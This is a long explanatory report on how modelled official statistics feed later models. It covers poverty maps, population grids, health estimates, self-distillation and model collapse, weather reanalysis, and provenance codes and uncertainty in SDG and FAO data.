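An agency can restore the spread of the predictions by adding random variation to them, as the World Bank does with its household model before counting the poor. The share of villages below −1 would then be right, but the figure for each village would be less accurate. On the first model's map, the average squared error would double from 0.25 to 0.5. A later model trained on the altered figures would also average out the added variation, so the spread of its predictions would shrink again.

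### What the example assumes

The last two columns of the table require normal distributions. The R² values don't, but they require conditional independence, meaning that once the first model's prediction is known, the later models' covariates add no information about true wealth. This would be roughly true if the second model used a blurred version of the first model's covariates.

Under this assumption, training the second model on measured wealth would not improve it. Among villages with the same values for the second model's covariates, the first model's predictions and true wealth have the same average, so the second model would learn the same thing from either. However, testing it on new measurements would show that its R² is 0.675, not the 0.9 that testing on modelled labels gives. The accuracy is lost because the covariates are weak.

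The result is different if the successor has new information. Suppose a new satellite provides covariates that could explain 85 per cent of the variation in true wealth, with errors unrelated to those of the first model. A successor trained on the first model's map would have a true R² of about 0.80, better than the map's 0.75, because the map's errors are unrelated to the new covariates and so average out.

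The shrinkage remains, though. For villages at −2, this successor predicts an average of about −1.3, while the same model trained on measured wealth would predict −1.7. With enough data, the two versions would still rank the villages in the same order, because each prediction from the map-trained version is three-quarters of the other's. Researchers could estimate this factor by measuring wealth in a modest sample of villages, and correcting for it would raise the R² to 0.85.

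### Testing against a modelled map

Here are three successors trained on the first model's map, whose true R² is 0.75:

| Successor's covariates | R² against the map | R² against true wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the map's | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| New, equally informative | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| New, more informative | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The successor with the same covariates can reproduce the map perfectly, including its errors. The other two score lower wherever they don't reproduce those errors. A researcher who picked the successor that best matched the map would therefore reject the most accurate one.

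Noisy survey labels make a good model look worse than it is, as in the Mexican poverty tests. Covariates shared by the model and the labels make it look better than it is, so a high score against modelled labels is hard to interpret unless the researcher knows which covariates went into them.

*Know Thyself, Teach Thyself (2026)* describes a similar problem in models trained on their own output. The model that supplies the labels and the one that learns from them often make the same errors, so their agreement does not check the labels against anything outside the models. The paper suggests that examples where they disagree may be more useful for training. Places where two poverty maps disagree would likewise be good places to send interviewers, but a survey of only those places would miss the errors the maps share.

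### Population grids and night-time light

Shared covariates can also create a false relationship between two published datasets. Suppose a top-down population model divides a district's census total among grid squares in proportion to their brightness at night. A researcher who then compares the grid with night-time light will find a perfect correlation between population and brightness within the district, no matter where people really live. Real grids use many covariates, so the effect is weaker, but some of the correlation still comes from the method.

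In *Perspective on Applications of Gridded Demographic Datasets in Poor Data Settings*, Sorichetta (2019) warned researchers not to use a highly modelled population grid to predict any of the covariates used to build it, or to study how population relates to them. Sorichetta, who worked at WorldPop's university, advised using unmodelled population data for this work, or rebuilding the grid without the covariate in question. The paper recommended highly modelled grids for tasks that need the most accurate locations, such as estimating how many people a cyclone has affected.

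Researchers have rebuilt population grids without covariates that would bias a later analysis. According to Sorichetta, one team checked maps of carbon dioxide emissions in Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos against population grids made without night-time light, because the maps had used night-time light to locate the emissions. The United Nations Population Fund took the same precaution when it estimated how many pregnant women in 15 Pacific countries lived too far from emergency care. If a model had placed people near clinics because clinics were one of its covariates, the fund would have underestimated the distances.

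A grid made without night-time light as a covariate may put more people in the wrong squares. Leaving out night-time light also removes only the direct link. If another covariate, such as a map of built-up land, was itself made with night-time light, the circularity can return through that map.

### Health estimates and the index behind them

The Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, estimates deaths and illness from hundreds of causes in almost every country. Its figures are academic estimates, though the World Health Organization has used them to produce its own. The study also publishes a Socio-demographic Index, which combines income, education and fertility into one score per country. Many researchers test whether a GBD disease estimate rises or falls with the index.

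The estimates and the index are not always independent. *Temporal Models for Demographic and Global Health Outcomes in Multiple Populations* describes a GBD model whose three covariates are income per head, women's years of education, and the death rate from HIV among young children. The first two are close to two of the three parts of the index. The model also uses each country's own data where they exist. Where those data are sparse, the estimate depends more on income and education, so any relationship between the estimate and the index partly reflects the model's own equation. GBD's producers have acknowledged that the same elements can go into both the index and the disease models.

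*The global burden of vascular intestinal diseases* compared the index with GBD estimates for 204 countries and found a correlation of 0.84 for new cases but only 0.37 for deaths. The link could be real, since richer countries have more scanners and can diagnose more cases. It could also come partly from the model, if income or education was among its covariates for this disease. Repeating the comparison only in countries with good records of their own would help separate the two explanations.

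*Mapping geographical inequalities in childhood diarrhoeal morbidity and mortality* covers 94 low- and middle-income countries. Its maps combine 466 household surveys with covariates that include stunted growth, access to clean water, sanitation and night-time light. The paper warns that later comparisons of the maps with child growth, water or sanitation "must be interpreted carefully" because of possible circularity. It kept these covariates because leaving out known causes of diarrhoea would have made the maps less accurate and useful.

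They also estimated how many deaths better nutrition had prevented. The number of deaths came from their model, but they took the strength of the link between each risk and diarrhoea from outside evidence to avoid inferring the effect of nutrition from their own map. By their estimate, reductions in child growth failure since 2000 prevented 245,000 deaths in 2017, with an uncertainty range of 177,000 to 940,000.

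Combining several modelled maps can cause the same problem. *The overlapping burden of the three leading causes of disability and death* overlays separate maps of diarrhoea, malaria and lung infections among children in sub-Saharan Africa. The researchers expected the maps' shared covariates to push the estimates in similar directions. A district with high estimates on all three maps may really have high rates of all three diseases, or it may have covariate values that all three models associate with disease.

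### Retraining a model on its own predictions

Machine-learning researchers have studied a simple version of this loop, called self-distillation. They train a model, replace the original labels with its predictions, and train a second model of the same kind on the new labels. The second model is often more accurate than the first, even though the procedure adds no new information.

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, gave the first rigorous explanation. They studied models that look for the smoothest curve that fits the labels to within a set error. This preference for simple solutions is a form of regularisation, which helps a model avoid fitting noise. They broke the labels down into patterns, from broad trends to fine wiggles, and showed that each round of training multiplies the size of every pattern by

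d ÷ (d + c)

Here d is larger for patterns the model can represent easily, usually the broad ones, and c depends on how much error the model is allowed. The factor is always below 1, so every pattern shrinks, and those with a small d shrink fastest.

Suppose the truth is a broad pattern of size 1 with d = 9, and the labels also contain noise in a fine pattern of size 0.5 with d = 1. If c stays at 1, each round of training keeps 90 per cent of the broad pattern and half of the noise. After the first round, the total squared error is about 0.073. Retraining once on the predictions cuts it to 0.052, because the noise shrinks by more than the true pattern does. Another round raises the error to 0.077 and the next to 0.119, since little noise is left to remove and the true pattern keeps shrinking.

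In the real procedure, c tends to rise as the labels shrink, which speeds up the decline. Eventually the labels are so close to zero that a model can meet the error limit by predicting zero everywhere, and that model and every later one do so. If the labels measure wealth relative to the national average, the resulting map would show every village as having average wealth.

Mobahi and colleagues fitted a curve to 11 noisy points from a sine wave, then repeatedly refitted it to its own predictions. Refitting first improved the curve, then flattened it too much, and after four fits the solution collapsed. They also ran more than ten rounds of retraining with neural networks that classify small photographs. Accuracy on new photographs rose at first and then declined. They could see the decline because they tested each network against the original labels rather than the previous network's predictions.

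The theory also covers a model that fits its labels exactly, like the successor that scored 1.00 against the map. Such a model's predictions stay the same in every round instead of improving or shrinking.

Self-distillation repeats one kind of model with the same inputs, while in the official loop maps pass between models with different covariates. Self-distillation also begins with noisy original labels, but a published map has often had much of its noise removed already. A model trained on it may therefore gain less from further smoothing and may lose real variation from the start. This is an inference from the theory, and it would not apply to a map that still contained a lot of random error.

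### When a successor can beat its labels

A later model can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on if the errors in those labels are random with respect to its inputs, as with the noisy village surveys and the new satellite. It can also be more accurate if the first model fitted noise that retraining removes. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression (2026)* notes that a model trained only on another model's predictions can outperform that model but is not guaranteed to. For example, the networks behind Annual NLCD were only about as accurate as the older maps that supplied their labels.

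*Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation (2026)* compares training on another model's predictions with training on real labels, using a simple linear model. When there are more observations than parameters (the numbers the model has to learn), training on predictions cannot beat training on the real labels. When there are fewer, a well-chosen first model can reduce the successor's error. Large image models trained on a few thousand villages also have far more parameters than labels, but they are much more complicated than the linear model, so the result may not apply to them.

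Publishing probabilities helps with maps of categories. If a model gives a pixel a 55 per cent chance of being pasture and a 45 per cent chance of being grassland, a map that shows only "pasture" leaves out that uncertainty. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* cites work showing that models trained on another model's probabilities can tolerate more mistakes in the original labels and become more accurate than the model that produced the probabilities. USGS already publishes the probability of the category it chose for each pixel, which is part of what researchers would need.

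Researchers who have both measurements and predictions can train on a mixture. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression (2026)* studies a training target of this form:

(1 − ξ) × error against the original labels + ξ × error against the predictions

The weight ξ ranges from 0, where the model learns only from the original labels, to 1, where it learns only from the predictions. Choosing the best mixture requires the original labels. A researcher who downloads a finished poverty map usually has only the predictions, so ξ must be 1.

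## How this compares with AI models trained on AI-generated data

As AI-generated text and pictures spread across the web, developers of language and image models face a similar problem, which researchers have studied since 2023 under the name model collapse. Most of this work is on generative models, which produce new examples that resemble their training data. Their output is usually partly random, whereas a published poverty rate is a best estimate, so only some of the findings apply to official statistics.

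### Refitting a normal distribution

Suppose a statistician draws 20 values from a normal distribution, calculates their mean and variance, and throws the values away. They then draw 20 new values from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and repeat the process many times, recalculating the mean and variance from the new values each time. Each repetition is one generation.

The usual formula for estimating variance from a sample is right on average, but any one estimate may be well above or below the true figure. These errors multiply from one generation to the next, and equal percentage errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If one estimate is 20 per cent too high and the next is 20 per cent too low, the variance ends up at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of its starting value. After fifty such pairs, 13 per cent of the original variance is left. For samples of 20, the typical loss is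 about 5 per cent a generation.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance is certain to approach zero with any fixed sample size. The mean also drifts, because each generation starts from the previous generation's slightly wrong mean and there are no new measurements to correct it.

Rare values can vanish much sooner. Suppose 1 per cent of households fish for a living, and each generation is a sample of 100 households drawn in the proportions found in the previous one. The first sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing no fishing household, in which case no later sample can contain one. Shumailov and colleagues call this loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

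Larger samples slow all of this down. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined a version in which each generation copies the proportions in the last sample, as with the fishing households. The expected number of generations until only one value remains is proportional to the number of data points. For the normal distribution, the variance typically falls by only about 0.01 per cent per generation when each generation has 10,000 values.

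### Language models trained on their own text

Shumailov and colleagues made the idea widely known with an experiment on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They began by training it further on real text from wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to guess between, so lower is better.

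They then divided the training text into blocks of 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on it, used that model to produce another dataset, and continued for nine generations. They ran the experiment five times.

Performance on real text worsened by 20 to 28 points of perplexity when training included none of the original text. The loss was minor when training ran for longer and included a random 10 per cent of the original text at every generation. The later models' text became less varied, because they produced more of what the first model was likely to produce, but it also contained new errors that the first model would never have made.

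The experiment used one small model and doesn't isolate the sampling error of the normal distribution example. The team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. Beam search probably makes the text less varied by itself. It also makes the experiment more relevant to official statistics, because an agency publishes its best estimate rather than a random draw.

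### Replacing data or adding to them

Regression is closer to what statistical offices do. In *Model Collapse Demystified*, Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024) studied a chain of linear models in which each model's predictions, with random noise added, become the training labels for the next. They proved that the error relative to the truth grows in proportion to the number of generations.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data rarely replace old data completely. They used the same kind of chain to compare replacement, where each model trains only on labels from the one before, with accumulation, where each model trains on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far. The average squared errors are:

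Replacement: σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × n

Accumulation: σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, d is the number of covariates, T is the number of data points added per generation, and n is the number of models fitted so far. The sum in the accumulation formula is at most π²/6, or about 1.64, for any number of generations.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, so σ² is 100, and there are 10 covariates and 111 villages. The first model has a squared error of 100 × 10 ÷ 100 = 10, or a typical error of 3.2 points. By the tenth model, the squared error is 100 under replacement but only 15.5 under accumulation, which gives typical errors of 10 and 3.9 points. Under accumulation, the typical error never exceeds about 4.1 points, however many models follow.

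Accumulating data limits the error because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The tenth batch is a tenth of the data, so its noise moves the fit a tenth as far as it would if the model were fitted to that batch alone, and adds a hundredth as much squared error.

Experiments with larger models mostly gave the same result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The stories used as real data were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Error on these original stories rose under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. With a model that generates faces, error still rose slowly under accumulation, and details such as glasses disappeared. When the team replaced the data with increasingly large synthetic datasets, performance still got worse, though more slowly, so accumulation helps partly because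 it keeps the original data and not just because it provides more data.

Statisticians had described the first step of this process before anyone called it model collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) cites a 2020 result by Awan and Cai that when a model fitted to real data generates a synthetic dataset, an estimate from the synthetic data usually has twice the variance of one from the real data. The replacement formula also gives twice the variance when n is 2.

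### A small share of modelled labels

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a gloomier conclusion about mixing real and synthetic data. They analysed a linear model trained on a pool in which a share p of the labels follows a wrong rule. With plenty of data, the extra squared error is about

p² × D

where D is the average squared difference between the labels under the wrong rule and the right ones. The fitted rule lies between the right rule and the wrong one, at a distance from the right one that is proportional to p, and squaring that distance gives p².

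If the wrong labels are typically off by 10 points, D is 100. The error is then 10 points when all the labels in the pool are wrong, 5 points when half are, and a tenth of a point when 1 per cent are. Dohmatob and colleagues count even a tenth of a point as strong model collapse, because collecting more data with the same mix never removes it, though a statistical office would hardly notice an error that small.

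But the formula assumes that the wrong labels are scattered at random among the right ones. In official data, modelled values are concentrated where surveys are sparse, so a successor model can learn the full 10-point error in those places, even if they make up only 1 per cent of the country.

### Eight definitions of collapse

Much of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some require error to grow without limit. Others count any increase in error, the loss of rare cases, or output unlike anything in the real data.

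In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word only for error that keeps growing, so they took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that error is unlikely to keep growing in large AI models, because developers keep their old data and filter what they add. They expect rare cases to be lost, but can't say how many or how fast. At the end of 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* noted that the field still had no general definition of collapse.

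For poverty maps, losing rare cases is probably the most important of the eight, because the poorest villages are among the rare cases.

### New measurements in every round

In the accumulation studies, the original data stay in the pool but nobody measures anything new. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) adds new measurements. In its version of the normal distribution example, each new batch contains some real values and some from the latest fitted model. The statistician can't tell them apart and pools everything.

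Researchers have proved that the estimates still converge on the truth if a fixed share of each batch is real, however small. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. But convergence may be far too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, doubling the data eventually halves the squared error of the mean, as with purely real data. If 90 per cent is synthetic, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99 per cent it takes about a million billion times as much.

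Turgeman and Tirer also calculated how much it would help to know which values are real. With a million values in the pool and 90 to 95 per cent of each new batch synthetic, discarding the synthetic ones would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold. This is a strong argument for publishing provenance with official figures, although the calculation is for a normal distribution, not a poverty map.

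Turgeman and Tirer's optimistic result is compatible with the more pessimistic one in *Strong Model Collapse* because the setups differ. In every round, Turgeman and Tirer refit the model that generates the synthetic values, so the real data gradually correct it. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the synthetic values come from a wrong rule that never changes. An agency that refits its model each year to new survey data is in the better position. Researchers who keep downloading an old table of estimates are in the worse position, because the table's errors are never corrected.

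Other recent results show that outside information can prevent collapse. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) found that, for a broad family of simple models, adding a single outside data point may be enough. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) tested a type of image generator on simulated data, and its output stayed stable when 90 per cent of the data in each round were fresh. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model trained entirely on another model's output did not collapse if the other model drew only on stable sources.

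None of these conditions guarantees accuracy. A published map that puts every forest village 10 points too low is a stable source, and later models trained on it can repeat the same error without collapsing.

### Best estimates instead of random draws

Official estimates resemble AI outputs that re-enter datasets as annotations or observations, as described in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026). Both kinds of data lose extreme values, and real measurements limit the damage in both cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for keeping repeated training stable.

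The extremes disappear for different reasons, however. In the normal distribution example, they disappear because each sample is finite, and a large sample almost stops the loss. An official estimate is usually a conditional mean, the average for places with the same covariates, so shrinkage removes variation at the first step whatever the sample size. The satellite map with an R² of 0.75 lost a quarter of the true variance as soon as the agency made it. Repeated random draws of 20 values would typically take five or six generations to lose that much, and draws of 10,000 values would take almost 2,900.

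Conditional means are safer in another respect. In the replacement formula, error grows steadily because every generation adds random noise to the labels. If an agency publishes predictions without added noise, a later linear model with the same covariates and enough data will reproduce the first model exactly, and its error won't grow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left labels without randomness to future work. The closest theory is Mobahi and colleagues' work on self-distillation, in which repeated smoothing can help at first and then flatten the predictions.

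Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe found that error can increase even without noise if each model has fewer data points than covariates. If every generation uses the same places, the error rises once and then stays level, but if each generation uses new places, it keeps rising. This could matter for satellite models that extract thousands of image features but are trained on only a few hundred surveyed villages, though the proof covers only linear models.

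Generations of official data also last much longer. Researchers can run ten generations of a small language model in weeks, while the National Land Cover Database (NLCD) has had only about half a dozen editions since its 2001 map. Errors have had few opportunities to build up, but an error can stay in use for years.

Official figures may also displace other estimates. The web contains many accounts of the same event, but a country normally has one official poverty rate for each district, and researchers tend to download the latest edition. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* concludes that variety among models helps. Publishing several independent estimates for a district might help similarly, but this is an analogy, not a finding about statistics.

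Finally, a census can reset the series, because new measured labels set n back to 1 in the replacement formula. If a country fits three models in a chain between censuses, the squared error never exceeds three times its starting value. But a census resets only the quantities it measures, and many censuses collect no data on income. Their population counts may also be incomplete, as Papua New Guinea's 2024 count probably was.

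### Replacement and accumulation in official statistics

Several official programmes fit neither replacement nor accumulation exactly, because they collect new measurements in every round, as in Turgeman and Tirer's study.

| Official case | Closest regime | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US county poverty | New measurements every year | The labels come from each year's survey, not from earlier model estimates |
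| US crop map, crop categories | New measurements every year | Farmers report what they planted |
| US land cover, non-crop categories | Replacement | Earlier maps supply most of the labels for later ones |
| Canada's September crop yields | Accumulation of measured data | The model trains on farmers' reports since the late 1980s, and a later survey replaces its estimates |
| India's insured crop yields | A mixture, moving towards replacement | Modelled yields are taking over from crop cuts |
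| UK Labour Force Survey | New measurements every quarter | About one record in seven is imputed |
| Papua New Guinea's population | Replacement, then a reset | Official projections started from a modelled total, and a census followed |

India's case could change the most. The insurance threshold is based on yields from the past seven years, so once a state such as Madhya Pradesh has relied entirely on technology for seven seasons, its threshold will include no direct yield measurements.

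The land-cover loop is the clearest case of replacement, yet the maps' accuracy has stayed about the same. One possible reason is the large amount of training data. Under the replacement formula, each generation adds σ²d ÷ (T − d − 1) to the squared error. This is tiny when T is in the millions, as it is for labelled pixels, unless the model is also enormous. But the formula is for linear models with random noise, and it doesn't cover consistent mistakes about a whole type of land.

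Satellite wealth maps would move towards replacement only if published estimates took the place of household interviews as their labels.

### Weather models trained on a modelled past

AI weather forecasting shows that models can learn well from model-generated estimates. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) compares ten AI weather models, all trained mainly on ERA5, which provides hourly estimates of the state of the global atmosphere since 1940. According to *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), such models now match the best physics-based forecasts and beat them at some medium-range tasks.

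ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather from a forecast model and historical observations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes it with the physics-based model it used for forecasting in 2016. The model predicts the weather a few hours ahead, the system corrects the prediction with observations from that time, and the next prediction starts from the corrected state. This process provides estimates of temperature or wind where nobody measured them.

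Observations limit how far the model's errors build up. Suppose the model adds 1 degree of error to a region's temperature at every step. Without observations, the region would be 10 degrees too warm after ten steps. If the system instead averages each prediction with accurate thermometer readings, giving each half the weight, the error levels off at 1 degree, because each step adds another degree and the averaging halves the total. If there are few thermometers and their readings get only a fifth of the weight, the error levels off at 4 degrees.

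Regular observations keep the error from growing but don't eliminate it, and more of it remains where observations are sparse. Poverty maps have no comparable supply of observations to correct them.

The loop is also still open, because ERA5's own forecast model is physics-based and didn't learn from the AI forecasts that use ERA5 for their training labels. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* notes that many AI systems for estimating the current state of the atmosphere are trained to reconstruct a reanalysis such as ERA5. If a future reanalysis used one of these systems, the loop would close, though new observations could still enter at every step.

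ERA5 has known biases that AI models can inherit. According to *AtmoRep* (2023), ERA5 shows too much light and moderate rain and too little heavy rain, and its biases may change over time as the available observations change. Its lower stratosphere is also too warm from 2000 to 2006. Before training *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), a model for forecasts several weeks ahead, its developers replaced the upper-air data for those years with a corrected version. They could do this because ECMWF had found and documented the error and published a correction.

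More direct evidence shows that AI models depend on the particular record they learned from. Daily forecasts have to start from current data, which come from a newer ECMWF model with a finer grid than the reanalysis used for training. *WeatherReal* (2024) reports that this switch reduces the AI models' skill. The models also lose accuracy on extremes. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* found that models trained to minimise squared error have too little fine-scale variation compared with ERA5, which is the same kind of shrinkage as in the poverty maps.

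Researchers also use ERA5 to score the models that were trained on it. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, uses ERA5 as ground truth. It acknowledges that observations only loosely constrain ERA5's rainfall and some of its climate trends. A model that copied ERA5's rainfall errors would score higher for doing so.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeated some of its tests against data from ECMWF's daily forecasting system and got broadly consistent results. This is somewhat reassuring, but that data and ERA5 both come from versions of the same physics-based model and may share errors. *WeatherReal* is instead a benchmark of weather station measurements, so a forecast that has copied an error from ERA5 gets no credit for it.

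## What happens to uncertainty when an estimate is published

A researcher can give an uncertain label less weight only if it comes with a measure of its uncertainty. Statistical models usually produce one. In the earlier example, the district's published poverty rate of 22 per cent had a standard error of about 3.6 points, which gives a 90 per cent interval from 16 to 28 per cent.

The statistician's output contains all three numbers, and a technical report may include them. The headline table often shows only the 22, since three figures per district are hard to read, and the downloadable file may copy the table. A research team then trains a model on the 22 as if it were exact. The U.S. Census Bureau publishes an interval with every county poverty rate, but Papua New Guinea's statistical office left the interval out of its booklet on the modelled population.

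### What an interval covers

The interval from 16 to 28 allows for sampling error and for the usual differences in poverty between districts with the same covariates. If the office's assumptions are right, about nine in ten such intervals contain the true rate.

Much can go wrong that those assumptions don't cover. The relation between the covariates and poverty may differ in this district, as with the closed mine, or it may have changed since the survey because of a drought. The inputs may also be biased. Suppose interviewers everywhere have trouble finding the poorest households, so the survey puts every district's rate 5 points too low. The model learns from the survey, so the published rates are also 5 points too low, but the intervals are no wider and contain the true rate only about 60 per cent of the time.

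A larger survey that missed the same households would produce intervals that contain the true rate less often. If it cut the standard error to 1 point, fewer than one interval in a thousand would contain the true rate. A researcher who weighted labels by their published precision would give these labels the most weight.

### Adding up districts

Intervals for separate areas can't simply be added together. Suppose each of 100 districts has an estimated 2,000 poor people, with a standard error of 300. The total is 200,000, and its standard error depends on how far the districts' errors are related:

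variance of the total = n × s² × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of districts, s is the standard error of each district's estimate, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of any two districts. If the errors are unrelated, the total has a standard error of 3,000. If every district is wrong by the same amount in the same direction, the standard error is 30,000. A researcher who adds up all the lower limits and then all the upper limits is assuming this second case. A correlation of only 0.1 gives about 9,900, more than three times the figure for unrelated errors.

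A file that gives only lower and upper limits for each district omits the correlations between the districts' errors, which are needed to calculate the uncertainty of a total. The model's builders can often estimate that uncertainty by simulating thousands of complete maps, adding up the districts in each one and measuring how much the totals vary. Anyone else would need the simulated maps or the correlations, and agencies seldom include either in a download.

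The same problem affects the figures for the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the United Nations' targets for 2030. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Note to the reader* (2026), most values in the latest SDG report are regional averages weighted by population. International agencies often adjust the national figures behind them and estimate missing ones. If one model supplied the estimates for many countries in a region, its errors would be related, and averaging would not remove them.

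### Imputed values and Rubin's rule

Imputation can hide uncertainty in a direct estimate. If an office fills each blank once and then calculates the standard error in the usual way, it treats its guesses as reported answers. Multiple imputation, developed by the statistician Donald Rubin, avoids this by filling each blank several times. Each time, the office draws a value at random from the range that is plausible under its model, so the completed datasets differ.

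Suppose an office makes five completed datasets, and they give poverty rates of 29.2, 29.4, 30.0, 30.6 and 30.8 per cent. The office publishes the average, 30 per cent. Rubin's rule gives its variance:

T = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

W is the ordinary sampling variance, averaged over the datasets. B is the variance of the estimates across datasets, which reflects how much the guesses matter. The number of datasets is m, and the 1/m accounts for the slight uncertainty that comes from averaging only a few.

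In this example, m is 5 and B is 0.5. If W is 1.0, T is 1.0 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 1.6, so the standard error is 1.26 points. An office that treated the imputed values as measured would report a standard error of 1.0, which is too low by about a fifth. Its 95 per cent interval would contain the true rate only about 88 per cent of the time.

The rule works only if the imputation model is sound. Suppose that, among families of the same size and schooling, the poorer ones are more likely to refuse to answer the question about spending. A model that uses only size and schooling will overestimate the missing spending figures in all five datasets. The datasets will still give similar estimates, so B will stay small.

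Anyone who receives only one completed dataset can't calculate B, the variance between imputations. The UK's Labour Force Survey, for instance, carries forward earlier answers, which gives each missing answer one value and no spread. A researcher who knew which records were imputed could at least leave them out or impute them again several times.

### Codes for measured and modelled values

Some databases give each value a code that shows where it came from. The UN's SDG database distinguishes, among other things, country data, country data adjusted by an international agency, estimated data and modelled data. "Estimated" means that the agency worked from measurements of the same variable, such as surveys from other years. "Modelled" means that the country had no data on the variable, so the agency predicted it from covariates. This distinction is useful for anyone choosing training labels,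 because a modelled value contains no local measurement of the variable.

Development Initiatives' *Is the SDG monitoring framework broken?* (2023) found that countries were the main source of the 2019 values for only 44 per cent of 194 indicators. The other 56 per cent were not all modelled, since they included figures that an agency had only adjusted. These percentages are of indicators, so they don't give the share of individual values that came from a model.

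The codes can be wrong. Development Initiatives heard that some agencies were confused by the system and had reported incorrect codes. For one series on food insecurity in 43 sub-Saharan African countries, it found four codes or combinations of codes. One combination labeled the same value both as country data that an agency had adjusted and as data that the agency had produced itself from country data.

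Countries are supposed to check estimates before publication. *Guidelines on Data Flows and Global Data Reporting for Sustainable Development Goals* (2018), by the IAEG-SDGs, the group of national statisticians who oversee the indicators, gives a country a month to respond to an agency's estimate. If nobody replies after a reminder, the agency may treat the silence as agreement. Development Initiatives gives the period as two weeks. It cites a study of 38 mostly European countries, which found that agencies' contact details were often out of date and that most of the countries that responded had received no request to validate the data. If a country objects and the two sides can't agree, the estimate stays out of the database, but the agency may still use it in regional and global averages.

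The IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026) reports that agencies still often publish modelled or adjusted data and that checks by countries remain uneven. Meanwhile, the database has grown from 330,000 values in 2016 to more than 3 million.

In Malaysia, the trend in child mortality depends on the source. According to the country's own figures, deaths among children under five fell from 8.8 per 1,000 births in 2018 to 6.9 in 2020. The UN database, which marked its figures as estimates, had 8.4 in 2018 and 8.6 in 2020. The national records may have missed some deaths, or there may have been a real improvement that the UN estimates didn't capture. A model trained on the UN series would learn that child mortality in Malaysia had hardly changed, and its developers could tell only from the code that this trend was an estimate.

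FAOSTAT, the database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), has a similar system for crops and food. *Global Expanded Nutrient Supply (GENuS) Model*, a study of the nutrients in national diets, explains that FAO tags each value as official, unofficial, estimated or imputed. In 39 countries, more than three-quarters of the fruit or vegetable supply was in catch-all categories such as "Fruit, fresh nes" ("not elsewhere specified"). Countries had reported some of these amounts, and FAO had calculated others as the difference between two sources that disagreed. The researchers needed the tags to tell them apart.

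Health researchers instead have a reporting standard, the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER), which a working group convened by the World Health Organization published in 2016. Its 18-item checklist covers the data sources, the method, the computer code and the uncertainty of the results. Producers should also state which sources of uncertainty their intervals leave out, which neither the SDG codes nor the FAO flags can show. But GATHER applies to a study as a whole, so someone who downloads one country's death rate has to check the study's list of data sources to find out whether that country had any data.

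### From the database to the training file

A code for the origin of a value helps later users only if it stays with the value, and in the SDG system agencies can leave it out from the start. The United Nations' *Guidelines for the Global Data Structure Definition for Sustainable Development Goals Indicators* (2021) set the format in which agencies and countries exchange the data. The unit of measurement is mandatory, but the origin code and the upper and lower limits of the value's interval are optional. Every record also shows whether a country or an international agency supplied the value, but this is a poor substitute for the origin code because an agency has to enter "Global" even when it passes on a country's own figure unchanged.

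Printed tables keep even less information about uncertainty. In the United Nations' *Statistical Annex I and II* (2025), a single asterisk marks data that "are provisional, estimated, or include a major revision", so a reader can't tell whether a marked figure is a preliminary count or the output of a model.

The distinction can also disappear when someone builds a new dataset. The documentation of one dataset in the World Bank's catalogue describes everything taken from FAOSTAT or the Bank's World Development Indicators as "actual data", and uses "estimates" only for values the compilers calculated themselves. Both databases contain estimates, so a value that FAO had imputed would be labelled "actual data" in the new dataset.

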